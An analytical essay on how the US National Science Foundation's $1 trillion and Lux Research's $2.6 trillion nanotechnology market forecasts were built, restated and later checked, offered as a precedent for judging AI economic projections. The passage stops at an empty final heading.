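# Trillion-Dollar Nanotechnology Market Forecasts as a Precedent for AI Economic Projections

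## How the National Science Foundation arrived at $1 trillion, 2000 to 2003

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) to obtain properties that the bulk material lacks. Gold particles a few tens of nanometres across, for example, look red when suspended in water. Engineers work at this scale on products as different as the magnetic layers in hard disks, catalysts for oil refineries, drugs milled finely enough to dissolve, and the transistors in computer chips. In March 2001 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, published a projection that the nanotechnology market would exceed $1 trillion a year within 10 to 15 years. In 2004 the consultancy Lux Research forecast $2.6 trillion for 2014. Both dates have passed, so the two forecasts can help readers judge how far to trust a trillion-dollar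 forecast about artificial intelligence.

### Sales, value added and GDP

A market size is the yearly sales revenue of whatever goods a forecaster decides to include, and that discretion causes most of the problems with the nanotechnology numbers. Value added is a producer's sales minus the cost of the inputs it bought. Gross domestic product (GDP) sums value added across a country, so it does not count the same input twice.

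These measures can differ by a factor of 1,000. In 2007 Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* took an example from a report by Cientifica, another consultancy, in which a drug company puts 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial into a dose that sells for $100, and the forecaster counts $100. If the drug company bought no other inputs, the maker of the nanomaterial added 10 cents of value and the drug company added $99.90, so together they add $100 to GDP. A forecaster sizing the market for nanomaterials would count 10 cents. One sizing the market for nano-enabled products, meaning finished goods with some nanoscale component, would count $100, and one adding both stages together would get $100.10, which counts the nanomaterial twice.

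None of those figures measures how much the particles added. If the company could have sold an older version of the drug for $95, the particles added closer to $5.

### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

Mihail Roco, the NSF's senior adviser for nanotechnology, led both the trillion-dollar projection and the campaign for research money that it grew out of. Roco recalled in *The US National Nanotechnology Initiative after 3 years (2001–2003)* (2004) that he gathered a small group of researchers and officials in November 1996 to develop a vision for the field. The group spent the next two years on surveys, including a worldwide study of universities, companies and governments. In March 1999 he went to the White House to propose a National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) with a budget of half a billion dollars. More than two dozen other topics were competing for the same priority, and by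 his account few experts gave nanotechnology even a small chance.

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at the California Institute of Technology in January 2000. On 7 February the White House sent Congress the plan, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), with a letter calling it a top priority. Roco's *The Vision and Action Plan of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* reports that Congress approved $422 million for the 2001 fiscal year, up from $270 million the year before. By fiscal 2004 the initiative was coordinating about $850 million of spending across 16 departments and agencies.

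Roco listed the $1 trillion estimate among the main reasons for creating the programme. In 2004 he said that the estimate dated from 1999 and was based on the worldwide study and on "direct contacts with leading experts in large companies" in the United States, Japan and Europe. But in *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology* (Roco, 2003), he had dated it to 2000 and said it was based on an analysis of existing industrial research.

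The date matters because the published sector figures come from an NSF workshop in September 2000 and from private communications in 2000 and 2001. If the 1999 date is right, Roco had the total before he had most of the sector figures behind it. He also asked companies that were already investing in nanotechnology, and they were unlikely to tell a sympathetic official that it would stay small. Their answers could still have been correct, but nobody involved had much reason to guess low.

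### The sector figures

Roco and the sociologist William Bainbridge edited the workshop's proceedings, *Societal Implications of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*, and set out the economic case on pages 3 and 4. Their largest item was nanostructured materials and processes, at $340 billion a year within ten years, followed by electronics at $300 billion. They put pharmaceuticals at over $180 billion, assuming that about half of all drug production would come to depend on nanotechnology. They also projected $100 billion for catalysts used in chemical plants and refineries, and $70 billion for aerospace products.

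These five items add up to $990 billion. A sixth, better lighting, appears as $100 billion a year of saved energy, and including it brings the sum to $1.09 trillion. So the parts do roughly make the whole, provided one is happy to add them. There are several reasons not to be:

- Materials are inputs to the other sectors. A nanostructured alloy in an aircraft part, or a nanoscale film in a chip, can enter once under materials and again under the finished product.
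- Saved energy is not sales. A household that spends less on electricity shrinks somebody's revenue.
- The units differ from line to line. The editors wrote of market impact for materials, production for electronics and market value for aerospace.
- The catalyst figure is an existing $30 billion business, growing at its historical rate of about 10% a year.

The editors got the materials and aerospace figures from the Hitachi Research Institute and the pharmaceutical figure from a scientist at the drug company Elan, all by "personal communication". These three figures total $590 billion, about 60% of the five-sector total, and the editors did not publish the calculations behind them. Hitachi's analysts may have used a careful model, but a reader in 2001 could not have known whether their figures were more than guesses.

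### Robert Doering's semiconductor estimate

The electronics figure is different, because its author showed his reasoning. Robert Doering, of the chip maker Texas Instruments, started on page 74 from US chip sales of $77 billion in 1999. Over the preceding decade those sales had grown about fourfold, while the smallest features that manufacturers could print on a chip had shrunk about fourfold. He expected another fourfold shrink, from 180 nanometres to 45, by around 2012. If sales kept the same relation to feature size, they would grow fourfold again:

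$77 billion × (180 ÷ 45) = $308 billion, or about $300 billion.

This was a plausible forecast of chip sales. It implied growth of about 11% a year for 13 years, compared with roughly 15% a year in the previous decade. Trend extrapolation is a respectable way to forecast an established industry, although a single decade, which included the spread of the personal computer and the internet, is arguably weak evidence for a law connecting transistor size to revenue.

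The problem is that Doering's $300 billion forecast covers an established industry. Chip makers had been shrinking transistors for decades and would have continued whether or not anyone called it nanotechnology. Between 1999 and 2012, chip features shrank below 100 nanometres, at which point all of the industry's revenue counted as nanotechnology revenue by definition. About a quarter of the $300 billion is revenue the industry was earning before the forecast began, and the rest is growth that Doering expected from the existing trend. He was estimating the size of the chip business, so he had no need to separate out the contribution of new nanoscale science. Adding his figure to a nanotechnology total turned it into a claim about that contribution.

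Roco later changed what the figure covered. In 2004 he printed a chart of worldwide semiconductor revenue from 1970 onwards, extended it with industry forecasts to 2008 and with growth of 5% or 10% a year after that, and announced in the caption that "$300B nanotechnology revenues" from semiconductors would arrive in 2010 instead of 2015. Doering had started from US sales. The world market was far larger to begin with: the National Academies put it at $204 billion in 2000, with the US industry accounting for $102 billion. On the worldwide reading, then, the target required growth of less than half over a decade or more, where Doering's own version required sales to quadruple. It is not surprising that an easier target seemed likely to arrive early. (The choice matters for the score, too, since SelectUSA, a federal investment-promotion programme, reports 2012 sales of $151 billion for US firms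 and $292 billion for the world.)

In the same chart, nanotechnology revenue includes $20 billion at Intel and $25 billion at IBM and other makers of giant-magnetoresistance systems, the magnetic sensors that read hard disks. These products had nanoscale features, but they were already on sale three years into a programme whose promised benefits were a decade away.

### From dollars to workers and productivity

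In *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, Roco (2001) used the $1 trillion forecast to estimate employment. He divided it by $0.5 million of output per worker and got 2 million workers. He described that output per worker as relatively large, and it was higher than in the US chip industry, which was not labour-intensive. That industry employed 283,875 people in 2000 and had sales of $102 billion, or about $360,000 per worker. At that rate, $1 trillion of output would require 2.8 million workers.

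A larger problem is that Roco treated all 2 million workers as people who would need nanotechnology training. If the $1 trillion counts a drug or an aircraft part at its full price, the workers behind that revenue include everyone who packages the pills or drives the rivets. Roco divided the 2 million among regions according to where one company, Digital-Veeco, had sold its scanning probe microscopes, which researchers use to image surfaces atom by atom. The company had sold about 3,000 in ten years, 40 to 45% of them in the United States. He therefore estimated that the US would need 0.8 to 0.9 million trained people, Japan 0.5 to 0.6 million and Europe 0.3 to 0.4 million. Microscope purchases are a reasonable guide to where nanoscale research was going on in the 1990s, but they seem a much poorer guide to where factories would be hiring in 2015.

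In 2003 he added jobs in related areas to his estimate. He wrote that each information technology worker had led to another 2.5 such jobs, so 2 million nanotechnology workers would lead to 5 million more, for a total of 7 million. His verb also changed, from the 2 million workers that the trillion dollars of products would "require" to the 7 million jobs that nanotechnology had the potential to "create". A chip engineer who already had a job in 1999, and still had it when her employer's transistors shrank below 100 nanometres, would count among the workers required, but nanotechnology would not have created her job.

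The 2003 article also compares the $1 trillion to US GDP, of which it "represents about 10%". The comparison only gives a sense of scale, because the $1 trillion counts gross sales worldwide, while US GDP counts value added within the country. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that a tenth of the American economy was at stake.

Roco made the boldest of these claims, and it bears directly on GDP. Information technology, he wrote, had raised US productivity by more than 1% a year in the 1990s, about half of the total growth of 2.1%. He expected "a similar or possibly larger impact" from nanotechnology because it had a wider reach than a new generation of electronic hardware. In 2004 he again estimated a gain of at least 1% a year, in a world where half of newly designed advanced materials and manufacturing processes used control at the nanoscale.

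If hours of work stayed the same, an extra 1% of productivity growth a year for ten years would leave a $10 trillion economy about $1 trillion larger than it would otherwise have been. The resemblance to the market forecast is a coincidence. The productivity gain would be additional output in one country, whereas the market forecast mostly counts worldwide sales of things people would have bought anyway. Roco based the productivity figure on an analogy with computers, not on the sector estimates. The analogy also creates a risk of double counting, because faster chips were a large part of how information technology raised productivity, and the same chips are the second-largest item in the nanotechnology total.

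The 2001 report cautions that economists had barely begun to study the subject. This was fair, because the sales figures came mostly from companies and the growth figure from another technology's history, rather than from economic studies of nanotechnology.

### How the wording changed

Roco's August 2001 article already has two versions of the claim. The $1 trillion is "worldwide annual industrial production" in the abstract, but in the body it is the value of products that nanotechnology will affect. Other organisations then repeated the number, including ITI Techmedia, a Scottish technology-development body, and the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington.

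| Source | What the $1 trillion is | When |
|---|---|---|
| Roco, 2001, abstract | Annual industrial production | In 10 to 15 years |
| Roco, 2001, body | Products affected by nanotechnology | In 10 to 15 years |
| Roco, 2002 | Products affected by nanotechnology | In 10 to 15 years |
| Roco, 2003 | Annual impact of products in which nanotechnology plays a key role | By 2015 |
| Roco, 2004 | Products per year in which nanotechnology plays a key role | By 2015 |
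| ITI Techmedia | Products affected by nanotechnology | 2015, later moved to 2010 |
| Wilson Center | Impact on the global economy | By 2015 |

These phrases make different claims. "Affected by" is the weakest condition, and a car with a nanoparticle coating on its windscreen would arguably meet it, so that the car's full price would count. To "play a key role" is a stricter test, though nobody specified how large the role had to be. "Industrial production" suggests the output of a nanotechnology industry. An "impact on the global economy" sounds like $1 trillion of extra wealth, which none of the sector figures measured. The number stayed the same as the wording changed, so anyone who saw only the last version could not have known how much weaker the claim had originally been.

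In November 2001, a new lobby called the NanoBusiness Alliance separately projected a global market of $700 billion by 2008, according to the trade publication *Small Times* (Karoub, 2001). The Alliance had surveyed more than 150 companies but asked about future revenue only two years ahead. Some of the companies made microelectromechanical systems, machines measured in thousandths of a millimetre, which the NNI's definition of nanotechnology excludes. The Alliance and the NSF used different methods and definitions, but to a casual reader their forecasts would have looked like independent confirmation of each other.

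The date also changed as people repeated the forecast. Roco's original range was 10 to 15 years from 2000, or 2010 to 2015, and most people kept only the later date. ITI Techmedia then reported that the forecast had moved up five years to 2010, which was already the early end of Roco's range. In 2004, Roco himself claimed only that several targets would be met early, and his example was the chip revenue that he had restated as a world total.

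Roco's estimate of 0.8 to 0.9 million American jobs, which he had derived from microscope sales, reappeared ten years later in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Auxiliary Information on 2011 Testimony* (2011) as "up to one million nanotechnology workers", attributed to the NSF. Immediately below that figure, the document gives a forecast from the market-research firm BCC Research that worldwide nanotechnology sales would be about $26 billion in 2015. At Roco's ratio of half a million dollars in sales per worker, that would support 52,000 workers worldwide.

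## Lux Research's $2.6 trillion forecast and its critics, 2004 to 2009

In October 2004 Lux Research, a New York consultancy specialising in nanotechnology, published *Sizing Nanotechnology's Value Chain*, which was far more systematic than the NSF's list of sectors. Lux forecast that sales of products incorporating "emerging" nanotechnology would reach $2.6 trillion in 2014. This was more than twice the $1 trillion that the NSF had forecast for about the same date, and it covered a narrower set of technologies.

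### Stages and categories

Lux sorted goods into a value chain with three stages, as the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) explains. Nanomaterials are unprocessed ingredients such as nanoparticles and nanotubes. Nanointermediates are part-finished goods with nanoscale features, such as coatings and memory chips. Nano-enabled products are the finished goods that contain them. UPI's *Are Nano-Materials Over-Hyped* (2004) gives the example of Southern Clay Products, in Texas, which made clay nanoparticles that Basell, in the Netherlands, put into a composite plastic. Chevrolet used the plastic for the side mouldings of its 2004 Impala, making them 7% lighter.

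Lux also separated established from emerging nanotechnology. Established nanotechnology covers processes that manufacturers had used for decades and that happen to produce nanoscale structures, as in high-strength alloys and microchips with features below 100 nanometres. Emerging nanotechnology covers newer, deliberate innovations, such as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals) and drugs with nanoscale delivery systems. By Lux's count, sales in 2004 totalled $158 billion, with $146 billion from established nanotechnology and less than $13 billion from emerging nanotechnology.

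Leaving out the established part improved on the NSF's method, under which the existing chip business supplied nearly a third of the total. But the distinction was hard to apply in electronics. Lux expected new nanoscale chipmaking processes to supply much of the emerging revenue by 2009, and someone had to decide which processes were new and which were the industry's usual next step. Lux expected half of all electronics revenue to count as emerging by 2014, so that decision probably changed the forecast by hundreds of billions of dollars.

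### Interviews and models

Pharmaceutical Processing World's *$2.6 trillion in products will incorporate emerging nanotechnology* (2004) describes how Lux built the forecast. Its analysts divided the field into 42 product segments and interviewed more than 100 executives, researchers and academics. They added macroeconomic data from bodies such as the World Bank, and modelled the segments both bottom-up and top-down. The interviewees were all working to commercialise nanotechnology, so Lux relied on people with a stake in its success, as Roco had when he asked companies already investing in it.

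The most original part of Lux's forecast was a set of "evolutionary" models, which it built with Paul Ormerod of Volterra Consulting in London. Market forecasters usually fit a diffusion curve, in which sales of a new technology start slowly, rise steeply and then level off. Fitting one assumes the technology will succeed. Ormerod's models instead compared each nanotechnology with up to 10 or 12 competing technologies on seven or eight factors, which for memory devices included speed and capacity. The models produced likely, best and worst cases, but Lux announced a single figure for 2014.

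This seems a sensible way to assess whether a nanoscale memory chip will beat its rivals. But it can't determine how much of a computer's price to count if it does, and most of the $2.6 trillion depends on that choice.

### Adding up the stages

The numbers below come from *Nanotechnology Small Scale High Potential Industrial Tool Box* (2008), in which Harald Gruber, an analyst at the Frankfurt firm Silvia Quandt Research, reprinted Lux's figures for each stage.

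| Value chain stage | 2004 | 2014 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Nanomaterials | $0.13 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Nanointermediates | $0.85 billion | $742 billion |
| Nano-enabled products | $12.0 billion | $1,818 billion |
| Total | $13.0 billion | $2,573 billion |

Lux Research forecast total nanotechnology-related sales of $2.6 trillion in 2014, 200 times its $13 billion figure for nanomaterials that year. The total for 2004 was also $13 billion, so sales had to grow by about 70% a year for ten years to reach the forecast.

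The total is also a sum of the three rows, so it counts some goods more than once. The price of Basell's composite includes the clay, and the price of the Impala includes both. If nearly all the materials and intermediates end up in finished products, as the idea of a value chain implies, about $755 billion of the total is double counting, which leaves $1.8 trillion.

Lux also published a figure without this flaw, forecasting that products incorporating emerging nanotechnology would represent $920 billion of value added, or 2% of world GDP. The $2.6 trillion was 15% of world manufacturing output. Comparisons of nanotechnology with the size of the economy should have used the 2%. Even that overstates nanotechnology's contribution, because it includes the value workers add when they fit the Impala's engine and paint its doors.

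### Lux's defence

Lux's announcement openly defined the $2.6 trillion as sales of products that incorporate nanotechnology, and it dismissed the idea of a "mythical" nanotechnology market. Matthew Nordan, then Lux's vice president of research, told UPI that nanomaterials would disappoint investors. He expected brutal consolidation among the 200 or so producers, a "bloodbath" of patent lawsuits, and operating margins of 8% or 9% in a good year. One Houston company, by contrast, was talking of $5 billion in revenue opportunities from carbon nanotubes alone. Nordan's low expectations for the field's best-known products suggest that Lux was not simply promoting nanotechnology.

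Nordan made the positive case to a Senate committee in April 2008, arguing in *Change Required for the National Nanotechnology Initiative as Commercialization Eclipses Discovery* (Nordan, 2008) that nanotechnology is "an enabling set of technologies" that many industries use, not an industry itself. On this view, its effects lie in the goods that contain it, and sales of the raw particles are a poor measure of them. This is a fair point, since the price of silicon doesn't reflect the importance of computer chips either.

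### The critics

The National Research Council, which advises the US government, repeated Lux's main figures in its 2006 review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, but added that it "could not verify the basis for these estimates" or tell how they compared with others. The committee offered no estimate of its own. It lacked data linking research to the production of goods, and it called any assessment of nanotechnology's economic impact at that stage speculative.

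Michael Berger, who runs the website Nanowerk, objected to the counting method. He pointed out that US sales of colour pigments came to $2 billion or $3 billion a year, while a market for "color pigment-enabled products" would be worth many hundreds of billions, because manufacturers put pigments in paint, ink, plastics, textiles, cosmetics and paper. Nobody reports such a market, but if pigment makers ground their particles down to the nanoscale, analysts would count all those goods as nanotechnology, although only the particle size had changed. By the same method, Berger wrote, the nanotechnology market would include every Chevrolet Impala at its full price because of the mouldings.

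Berger conceded that Lux had labelled its number correctly, but complained that few people read the whole report, so the trillion-dollar figure circulates without the label. It is hard to blame this entirely on readers, because Lux chose to add the three stages together and lead with the total when it could have led with the $920 billion.

He was equally critical of Cientifica, the consultancy that gave the example of a $100 drug dose containing 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial. In *Nano-Growth* (2007), Jusko reported that Cientifica's forecast for 2015 was $1.5 trillion without semiconductors and electronics, and $2.95 trillion with them. Drugs and health care were to account for about 80% of the smaller figure, or $1.2 trillion. If all those products had the same ratio of nanomaterial to price as the $100 dose, they would contain $1.2 billion worth of nanomaterial in total.

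The timing of the projected growth was also odd. Cientifica put the market without semiconductors and electronics at $83 billion in 2007 and $263 billion in 2012, which implies growth of about 26% a year. The market would then have had to grow by nearly 80% a year to reach $1.5 trillion by 2015. In the same paper, Cientifica acknowledged that many of the predicted breakthroughs had failed to emerge and that there was little sign of a nanotechnology industry. It also credited the NSF with predicting 200 million nanotechnology workers, 100 times Roco's figure.

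### What a better measure would count

In *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology*, an IEEE Spectrum columnist replied to Berger that some products would not exist without their nanomaterials. He granted that nanoparticles in the paint do not make a whole Mercedes a nanotechnology product. But if a company cannot formulate a new drug without a nanoparticle, he argued, the drug's entire value depends on that particle, even if the particle costs only pennies.

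But the same is true of the drug's active ingredient and its clinical trials. Crediting the full $100 to each would add up to several times the price. The argument also works only when patients have no alternative. One of Nordan's examples was Tricor, a cholesterol drug that Abbott had reformulated with nanoparticles. Patients could already take the older formulation, so the nanoparticles contributed only the improvement over it.

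A better measure would therefore count the extra value of a product over whatever it replaces. In 2006, Lux found that nano-enabled products, such as antimicrobial refrigerators, sold for an average of 11% more than comparable goods, according to UPI's *Nano World* (2006). A product that sells for $111 in place of a $100 one brings in $11 of extra revenue, or about 10% of its price. Applying that share to the $1.8 trillion of finished products in Lux's forecast gives about $180 billion, one-fourteenth of the $2.6 trillion but still 14 times the forecast for nanomaterials.

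This figure is only an illustration. The 11% came from early products, and the premium could have shrunk as competitors copied them. Some of the extra revenue would also go on extra costs. But a price premium misses gains that go to the buyer. If a computer maker sells a much faster machine at last year's price, the premium is zero even though the customer is better off. These missed gains could be large, since Lux expected so much of the revenue to come from electronics. So the right number might be well above or below $180 billion, but it is very unlikely to be near $2.6 trillion.

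### Revisions

In July 2008 Lux forecast sales of $3.1 trillion for 2015, as IndustryWeek's *Nanotechnology Boom Expected by 2015* (2008) reported. This was higher than its earlier forecast of $2.6 trillion, which was for 2014, but lower than the earlier growth rate implied. Lux had projected growth of about 35% a year between 2012 and 2014, and one more year at that pace would have given about $3.5 trillion.

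The composition of the forecast changed much more than its total. In 2004 Lux had expected emerging nanotechnology to reach 4% of general manufactured goods by 2014. World manufacturing output was expected to be about $17 trillion, so those goods could supply at most $0.7 trillion, leaving at least $1.9 trillion for electronics and health care. In the 2008 forecast, materials and manufacturing supplied $1.8 trillion and electronics only $940 billion. Lux may have reclassified some goods. If it didn't, its analysts had changed their minds about where most of the money would come from and still arrived at a similar total, which is some reason to doubt the total.

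Estimates for past years also varied. In April 2008 Nordan told the Senate that about $88 billion of goods had incorporated emerging nanotechnology in 2007. Three months later Lux put the figure for the same year at $147 billion. The later estimate drew on a new survey of 31 corporations, which may explain part of the difference. Other firms' estimates for 2007 varied even more. PCI Magazine's *Study Forecasts High Growth for Global Nanotechnology Market* (2008) reports that BCC Research, which counted only nanomaterials, nanotools and nanodevices, estimated $11.6 billion.

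| Forecaster | Sales in 2007 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| BCC Research, May 2008 | $11.6 billion | $27 billion in 2013 |
| Cientifica, 2007, without semiconductors and electronics | $83 billion | $1.5 trillion in 2015 |
| Lux Research, April 2008 | $88 billion | $2.6 trillion in 2014 |
| Cientifica, 2007, with semiconductors and electronics | $135 billion | $2.95 trillion in 2015 |
| Lux Research, July 2008 | $147 billion | $3.1 trillion in 2015 |

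The highest estimate for 2007 is nearly 13 times the lowest. Forecasters who disagree this much about a past year are measuring different things, so better modelling of the future would not make their estimates agree.

In June 2009 Lux cut its 2015 forecast by 21%, to $2.5 trillion. Lux Research's *Economy Blunts Nanotech's Growth* (2009) attributes the cut to the recession, which had reduced production of cars and buildings and slowed the adoption of new technology. Because Lux counted the value of whole products, a fall in car sales would shrink its "nanotechnology" total even if every car contained as much nanotechnology as before. Lux had also grown more cautious about what the products were worth. Lux Research's *Profits in Nanotech Come From Intermediate Products, Not Raw Materials* (2009), published that January, warns that many of them were "only incremental improvements with small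 premiums".

### Who used the numbers

Consultancies sold the reports, and a trillion-dollar total was better publicity than a figure for particle sales. Lux had a further interest because it was a spin-off from Lux Capital, a venture capital firm that invested in young nanotechnology companies. Josh Wolfe, one of the venture firm's founders, had modelled an earlier nanotechnology report on Morgan Stanley's *The Internet Report*, which many credited with winning the bank business during the dot-com boom. He told Semiconductor Digest, in *New VC Firm's Report Outlines*, that he wanted to establish Lux as "a thought leader and early mover in nanotechnology".

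In October 2005 Lux Research and the fund manager PowerShares launched an exchange-traded fund that tracked Lux's own index of 26 nanotechnology companies. The following April, ETF Trends (2006) cited the $2.6 trillion forecast in an item on the fund's strong prospects. Lux stood to gain if investors became excited about nanotechnology. This does not show that its analysts inflated their figures, and their gloom about nanomaterials is evidence that they did not.

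Companies raising money could use the totals too. Berger described the pitch that a start-up needs only 0.1% of a trillion-dollar market to earn $1 billion. This calculation is meaningless if the market consists mostly of cars, computers and drugs that the start-up doesn't make. Gruber's 2008 paper for investors put the $2.6 trillion on its first page as nanotechnology's "market potential", though he later wrote in the same paper that "There is no nanotechnology market." Lux had forecast that 10 million manufacturing jobs would involve nano-enabled products, and Gruber reported this as 10 million new jobs. The paper profiled several German nanotechnology companies, and according to its disclosures, Gruber's firm had earned or expected investment banking fees from companies in the analysis.

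Nordan also cited the $2.6 trillion forecast in testimony urging Congress to renew the National Nanotechnology Initiative and shift some of its work towards manufacturing. He repeated there that nanotechnology was not a market. But a senator deciding on a research budget needed to know how much of the $2.6 trillion depended on the research, which neither Lux's total nor its value-added figure measured.

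## What was counted by 2015, and whether the forecasts came true

In February 2014 the NSF announced that its 2001 forecast of $1 trillion had come true two years early. Lux Research had surveyed the industry and put worldwide revenue from nano-enabled products at $339 billion in 2010, $514 billion in 2011, $731 billion in 2012 and $1,014 billion in 2013. BCC Research, which counted only nanomaterials, tools and devices, had forecast sales of about $26 billion for 2015. Both firms could be right about the goods they counted, so the NSF's forecast was met if all revenue from nano-enabled products is included, but missed by 97% if only nanomaterials, tools and devices are.

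### Who paid for the survey

The NSF and the National Nanotechnology Initiative's coordination office partly funded the survey, although the NSF's announcement, which Lab Manager reprinted, describes it as independent. The announcement also offered reporters an interview with Roco, who had made the forecast.

The $1 trillion total depended mainly on which firm did the counting. Lux reached it by counting finished goods at their full price, and BCC's method could not have produced it, however carefully BCC applied it. This does not mean that Lux manipulated its figures. The survey's total was far below Lux's own forecast of $2.6 trillion for 2014, and a firm manipulating its numbers would presumably have protected its own forecast first.

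Roco had been following Lux's numbers for some time. He put the world market at about $254 billion in 2009, roughly in line with his 2000 projection. *Nanoscale Science and Engineering at NSF* (Roco, 2011) gives about $300 billion for 2010. On Lux's figures, revenue then tripled in three years, growing by about 44% a year.

The NSF said people had challenged the forecast because nanotechnology products were unknown when it came out. But Roco's own slides show $30 billion of them on sale in 2000, and Berger objected mainly to how forecasters counted.

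### Whether Lux counted the same thing

The 2001 forecast included whole established businesses, such as chips and refinery catalysts, while Lux's survey covered only emerging nanotechnology. Lux had put established nanotechnology at $146 billion in 2004, so by the NSF's definition the total for 2013 was probably higher than the survey's figure. This favours Roco, but it also shows that the original definition was easy to satisfy.

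Lux's totals may count some goods twice, as its 2004 forecast did. *Nanotechnology in the Energy Sector* (Flynn, 2012), a presentation to the OECD by Lux analyst Hilary Flynn, divides the firm's 2009 figures into $1 billion for nanomaterials, $27 billion for intermediates and $223 billion for finished products. These add up to $251 billion, so close to Roco's $254 billion that his figure was probably also a sum of the three stages. Intermediates made up 11% of the 2009 sum, and Lux expected them to make up 19% by 2015. If Lux calculated its 2013 total the same way, finished products alone came to between $820 billion and $900 billion. Counting only those, the market would have reached $1 trillion in 2014, still earlier than forecast.

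The full-price problem is much larger. *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (Roco, 2023) describes the revenue as coming from products for which nanotechnology is "a condition for competitiveness", and says it covers only the first device or system that a nanoscale component goes into. By that description, a memory chip would count but the laptop around it would not. Lux's list of nano-enabled products, which Nordan gave the Senate Commerce Committee in 2008, includes cars, airplanes, computers and processed food. Few cars owe their competitiveness to nanotechnology, and none is the first device or system that a nanoscale component goes into. Unless Lux tightened its definition after 2008, Roco's description is stricter than the definition used to produce the number.

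Lux's figures for past years also seem to have changed. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Nanotechnology and Materials R&D in Japan (2018)* cites a Lux report that put sales at $850 billion in 2012 and $1.6 trillion in 2014. Roco's 2023 paper gives $1,190 billion for 2013, while the survey gave $1,014 billion.

| Year | Survey announced in February 2014 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $339 billion | $335 billion |
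| 2012 | $731 billion | $850 billion |
| 2013 | $1,014 billion | $1,190 billion |
| 2014 | – | $1,600 billion |

The later figures are 16% higher for 2012 and 17% higher for 2013, and they form a smooth series with the $1.6 trillion figure. The most likely explanation is that Lux revised its estimates upwards. The US figure for 2013, however, fell from $318 billion to $284 billion. The Japanese agency dates its source to 2014, so the 2014 figure was probably partly a projection.

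Sixteen months after the NSF's announcement, the Congressional Research Service told Congress in *Nanotechnology* (2015) that data on revenues and market share "are not available for assessing nanotechnology". A study for NIST, the US standards agency, found that the markets were still too unformed for routine economic statistics. Ouellette (2015), in *Economic Growth and Breakthrough Innovations*, wrote that different groups' estimates were hard to compare because there was no uniform international classification.

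### The narrow count

BCC's report *Nanotechnology: A Realistic Market Assessment* forecast a market of more than $26 billion in 2015, with growth of 11.1% a year, according to the American Ceramic Society. BCC had been more optimistic in 2008, when it forecast $27 billion by 2013.

The $26 billion is a forecast too, so it cannot strictly serve as an outcome, but a later figure suggests that it was about right. BCC Research, in *Global Nanotechnology Market Will Grow by over $100 Billion* (2023), valued the market at $57 billion in 2022. Working back from there at 11.1% a year gives about $27 billion for 2015, assuming BCC counted the same goods throughout. (BCC now expects growth of 22% a year to 2028, about twice the rate of the past.)

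Nanowerk welcomed the lower number. Dexter Johnson replied in IEEE Spectrum, arguing that a drug's whole value should be credited to its nanoparticles. His broader point, that sales of nanomaterials are only one measure of the economic effect, holds for mRNA vaccines. They do not work without lipid nanoparticles, the fatty shells that carry RNA into cells, and counting only the ingredients would miss nearly all of the vaccines' benefit. The right figure is probably between the two counts, which differ by a factor of about 40.

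### Workers and chip sales

Employment should be a good test, since workers are easier to define than revenue from nano-enabled products. Roco estimated that nanotechnology employed 400,000 people worldwide in 2008 and 600,000 in 2010, against his forecast of 2 million for 2015. The forecast could still have come true if employment had grown 27% a year over the remaining five years.

But he had not counted any workers. His 2011 slides again assume $500,000 of revenue per job, and dividing $300 billion by that gives 600,000 jobs. The 2023 paper gives 2.38 million workers for 2013, which is the revised $1,190 billion divided by the same $500,000. Its table then skips to 2020, so it has no figure for 2015. The job numbers were calculated from revenue, so the employment forecast had to come true whenever the revenue forecast did and adds no evidence.

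Other methods give quite different results. Flynn's presentation estimated that nanotechnology affected over 540,000 US manufacturing jobs in 2010, while Roco's figure for that year was 220,000 US workers. Flynn projected 3.1 million for 2015, but cautioned that nanotechnology had not necessarily created these jobs.

In its 2017 Economic Census, the US Census Bureau counted about 3,700 companies in nanotechnology research and development, with 171,000 employees and $42 billion in revenue, according to *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy* (Kiley, 2023). Roco had forecast 800,000 US workers for 2015. The census figure is about a fifth of that, but it is best read as a minimum because it covers only companies that named nanotechnology research as their main business, which excludes engineers at big chip makers, for example.

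Doering's forecast is the easiest to check. He expected US chip sales to reach about $300 billion by around 2012, but SelectUSA puts US firms' sales that year at $151 billion, about half that amount. Sales had grown by about 5% a year since 1999, not the 11% needed to meet his forecast.

Chip features shrank faster than Doering forecast, but revenue fell far short of his forecast. He expected features to reach 45 nanometres by about 2012. According to Time, chip makers began using a 65-nanometre process in 2007, and Intel had reached 14 nanometres by 2015, at least by the industry's own naming. His rule that sales rise in proportion as features shrink would have put US chip sales at about $990 billion by the time Intel reached 14 nanometres. Instead, buyers got many more transistors for their money, a large benefit that sales figures do not measure.

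Roco's 2004 restatement suggests comparing the same $300 billion with the world market. The 2012 figure for that market is $292 billion, which makes the forecast look excellent. Roco's 2023 paper may contain a similar switch from US to world sales. It reports that chips with features below 100 nanometres supplied $90 billion of a $150 billion industry in 2010, and about $350 billion of a $410 billion industry in 2020. The $150 billion total matches the sales of US firms. The $410 billion total is far too large for them unless their sales nearly tripled in a decade, so it looks like a world total. If so, much of the apparent growth in nanoscale chips comes from adding the sales of non-US firms.

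| Forecast | Basis of the count | Outcome | Share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF: $1 trillion by 2015 | Emerging nanotechnology at full price (Lux) | $1,014 billion in 2013 | About 100% |
| NSF: $1 trillion by 2015 | Materials, tools and devices (BCC) | $26 billion in 2015, itself a forecast | Under 3% |
| Lux: $2.6 trillion in 2014 | Emerging nanotechnology at full price (Lux) | $1.6 trillion in 2014 | About 60% |
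| Doering: $300 billion around 2012 | Chip sales of US firms | $151 billion in 2012 | About 50% |
| Doering's figure, as Roco restated it | World chip sales | $292 billion in 2012 | About 97% |

The third row is probably the most informative because Lux both made the forecast and measured the outcome. It apparently used much the same definition each time, so differences in counting explain little of the $1 trillion shortfall.

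### Why revenue fell short of Lux's forecast

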